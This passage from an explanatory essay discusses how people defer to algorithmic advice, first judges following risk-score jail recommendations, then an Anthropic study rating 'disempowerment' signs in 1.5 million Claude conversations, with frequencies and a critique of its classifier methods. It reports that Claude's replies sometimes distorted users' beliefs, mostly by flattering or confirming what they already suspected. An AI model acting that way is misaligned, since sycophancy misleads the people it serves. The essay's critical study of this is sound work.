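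That finding doesn't establish why judges behave this way. A judge might fear criticism, or she might read the recommendation as her court's policy on how much risk to take and accept it as legitimate, as the subordinates Simon described accepted a superior's decision. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2021), in which risk scores made people too sensitive to risk at the expense of other considerations. Participants in a laboratory don't face public anger for releasing a defendant, so fear of blame isn't the only possible cause.

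One way to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it is to compare defendants whose risk scores fall just above and just below the cut-off for recommending jail. The evidence about the two groups is nearly the same, so if judges jail many more of those just above the cut-off, the recommendation itself must have some effect.

Even this method can't show how often judges follow wrong advice, because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose an algorithm recommends jail for 100 people, the judge jails 80, and 4 of the 20 she releases cause trouble. She probably released the people she considered safest, so that 20% rate may not apply to the 80 she jailed. This also protects the judge, since no one can show that she jailed a particular person needlessly.

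### Handing decisions to a chatbot

People who ask a chatbot about their private lives seldom have to justify their decisions to an auditor. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that such users were handing over their judgement, analysing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were working for Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper.

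To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe signs of several problems. It also wrote descriptions, which the researchers grouped and summarised.

Three of the ratings concerned whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over actions and decisions that depend on the user's values. Another, "authority projection", covered users who treated Claude's judgement as superior to their own. The news site The Decoder and BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* give several of the frequencies.

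| Severe signs of | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| User in a vulnerable state | 1 in 300 |
| Emotional attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 3,900 |
| Potential to take over actions | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development.

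These figures don't measure how often people defer to Claude. Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference, which can be harmless, from losing touch with reality or with one's own values. They rated authority projection as severe when users explicitly submitted to Claude, such as by calling it "Master" and asking permission for everyday decisions. A user who told Claude that it was the expert on a subject would get only a mild rating, and someone who silently copied an answer because Claude seemed to know more would probably not be counted.

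### The limits of classification by a model

The model labeled some conversations as authority projection, and the researchers sorted 539 of these by type. In the most common type, users treated Claude as an expert or mentor. In the second most common, users placed themselves above Claude and demanded that it call them "Master", which is the opposite of what the researchers were looking for. Other conversations involved role play, in which a user may only be pretending to submit.

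Sharma and colleagues found that over 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on those that people had rated severe. The first filter also screened out slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

Small error rates can greatly distort counts of rare events. If the model wrongly found severe authority projection in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, about 39 per cent of the cases behind the figure of 1 in 3,900 would be mistakes. The published margins of error cover only sampling error. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against treating their rates as precise.

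Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether a user who asked Claude about leaving a partner then consulted three friends and stayed. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it can't directly confirm harm from single conversations. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it. They could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation, so the true figure is probably higher.

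### Reasons for handing decisions over

Conversations with stronger authority projection more often contained signs that the user had been led to believe something false or do something they regretted. That would fit the expertise account, but the same model rated both authority projection and these signs from the same text, and the categories overlap. For example, a user who says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance is both handing over moral judgement and treating Claude as an authority. Some of the association therefore comes from how the categories are defined.

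Signs of harm were also more common among users in distress. People in a crisis have less attention to spare, so they may welcome any acceptable answer. Some of the most dependent users asked questions such as whether to shower or eat first. They are unlikely to have thought Claude knew more about that than they did, and were more likely overwhelmed. But people in distress also talk more about relationships and health, where users handed over decisions more often anyway, so the association alone doesn't show that mental load was the cause.

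Time pressure is harder to see in these conversations because transcripts don't record whether a user was also minding a child or had a deadline. In one group, users asked Claude what to write to someone they were attracted to, often over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and received exact wording and advice on how many hours to wait before sending it. People who continue this long don't seem rushed, though each ready-made message still saves them the effort of composing one.

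Claude's replies could distort users' beliefs, most often by flattering or confirming what users already thought and much less often by inventing facts. Users typically brought a suspicion, asked Claude to confirm it and built on the confirmation. They may have trusted Claude more because it seemed to be on their side, but they held the belief before Claude endorsed it, so this is weak evidence that they adopted anything on Claude's authority.

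In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of positive ratings than average. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and shown signs of regret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because the people who leave ratings may have changed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with a chatbot.
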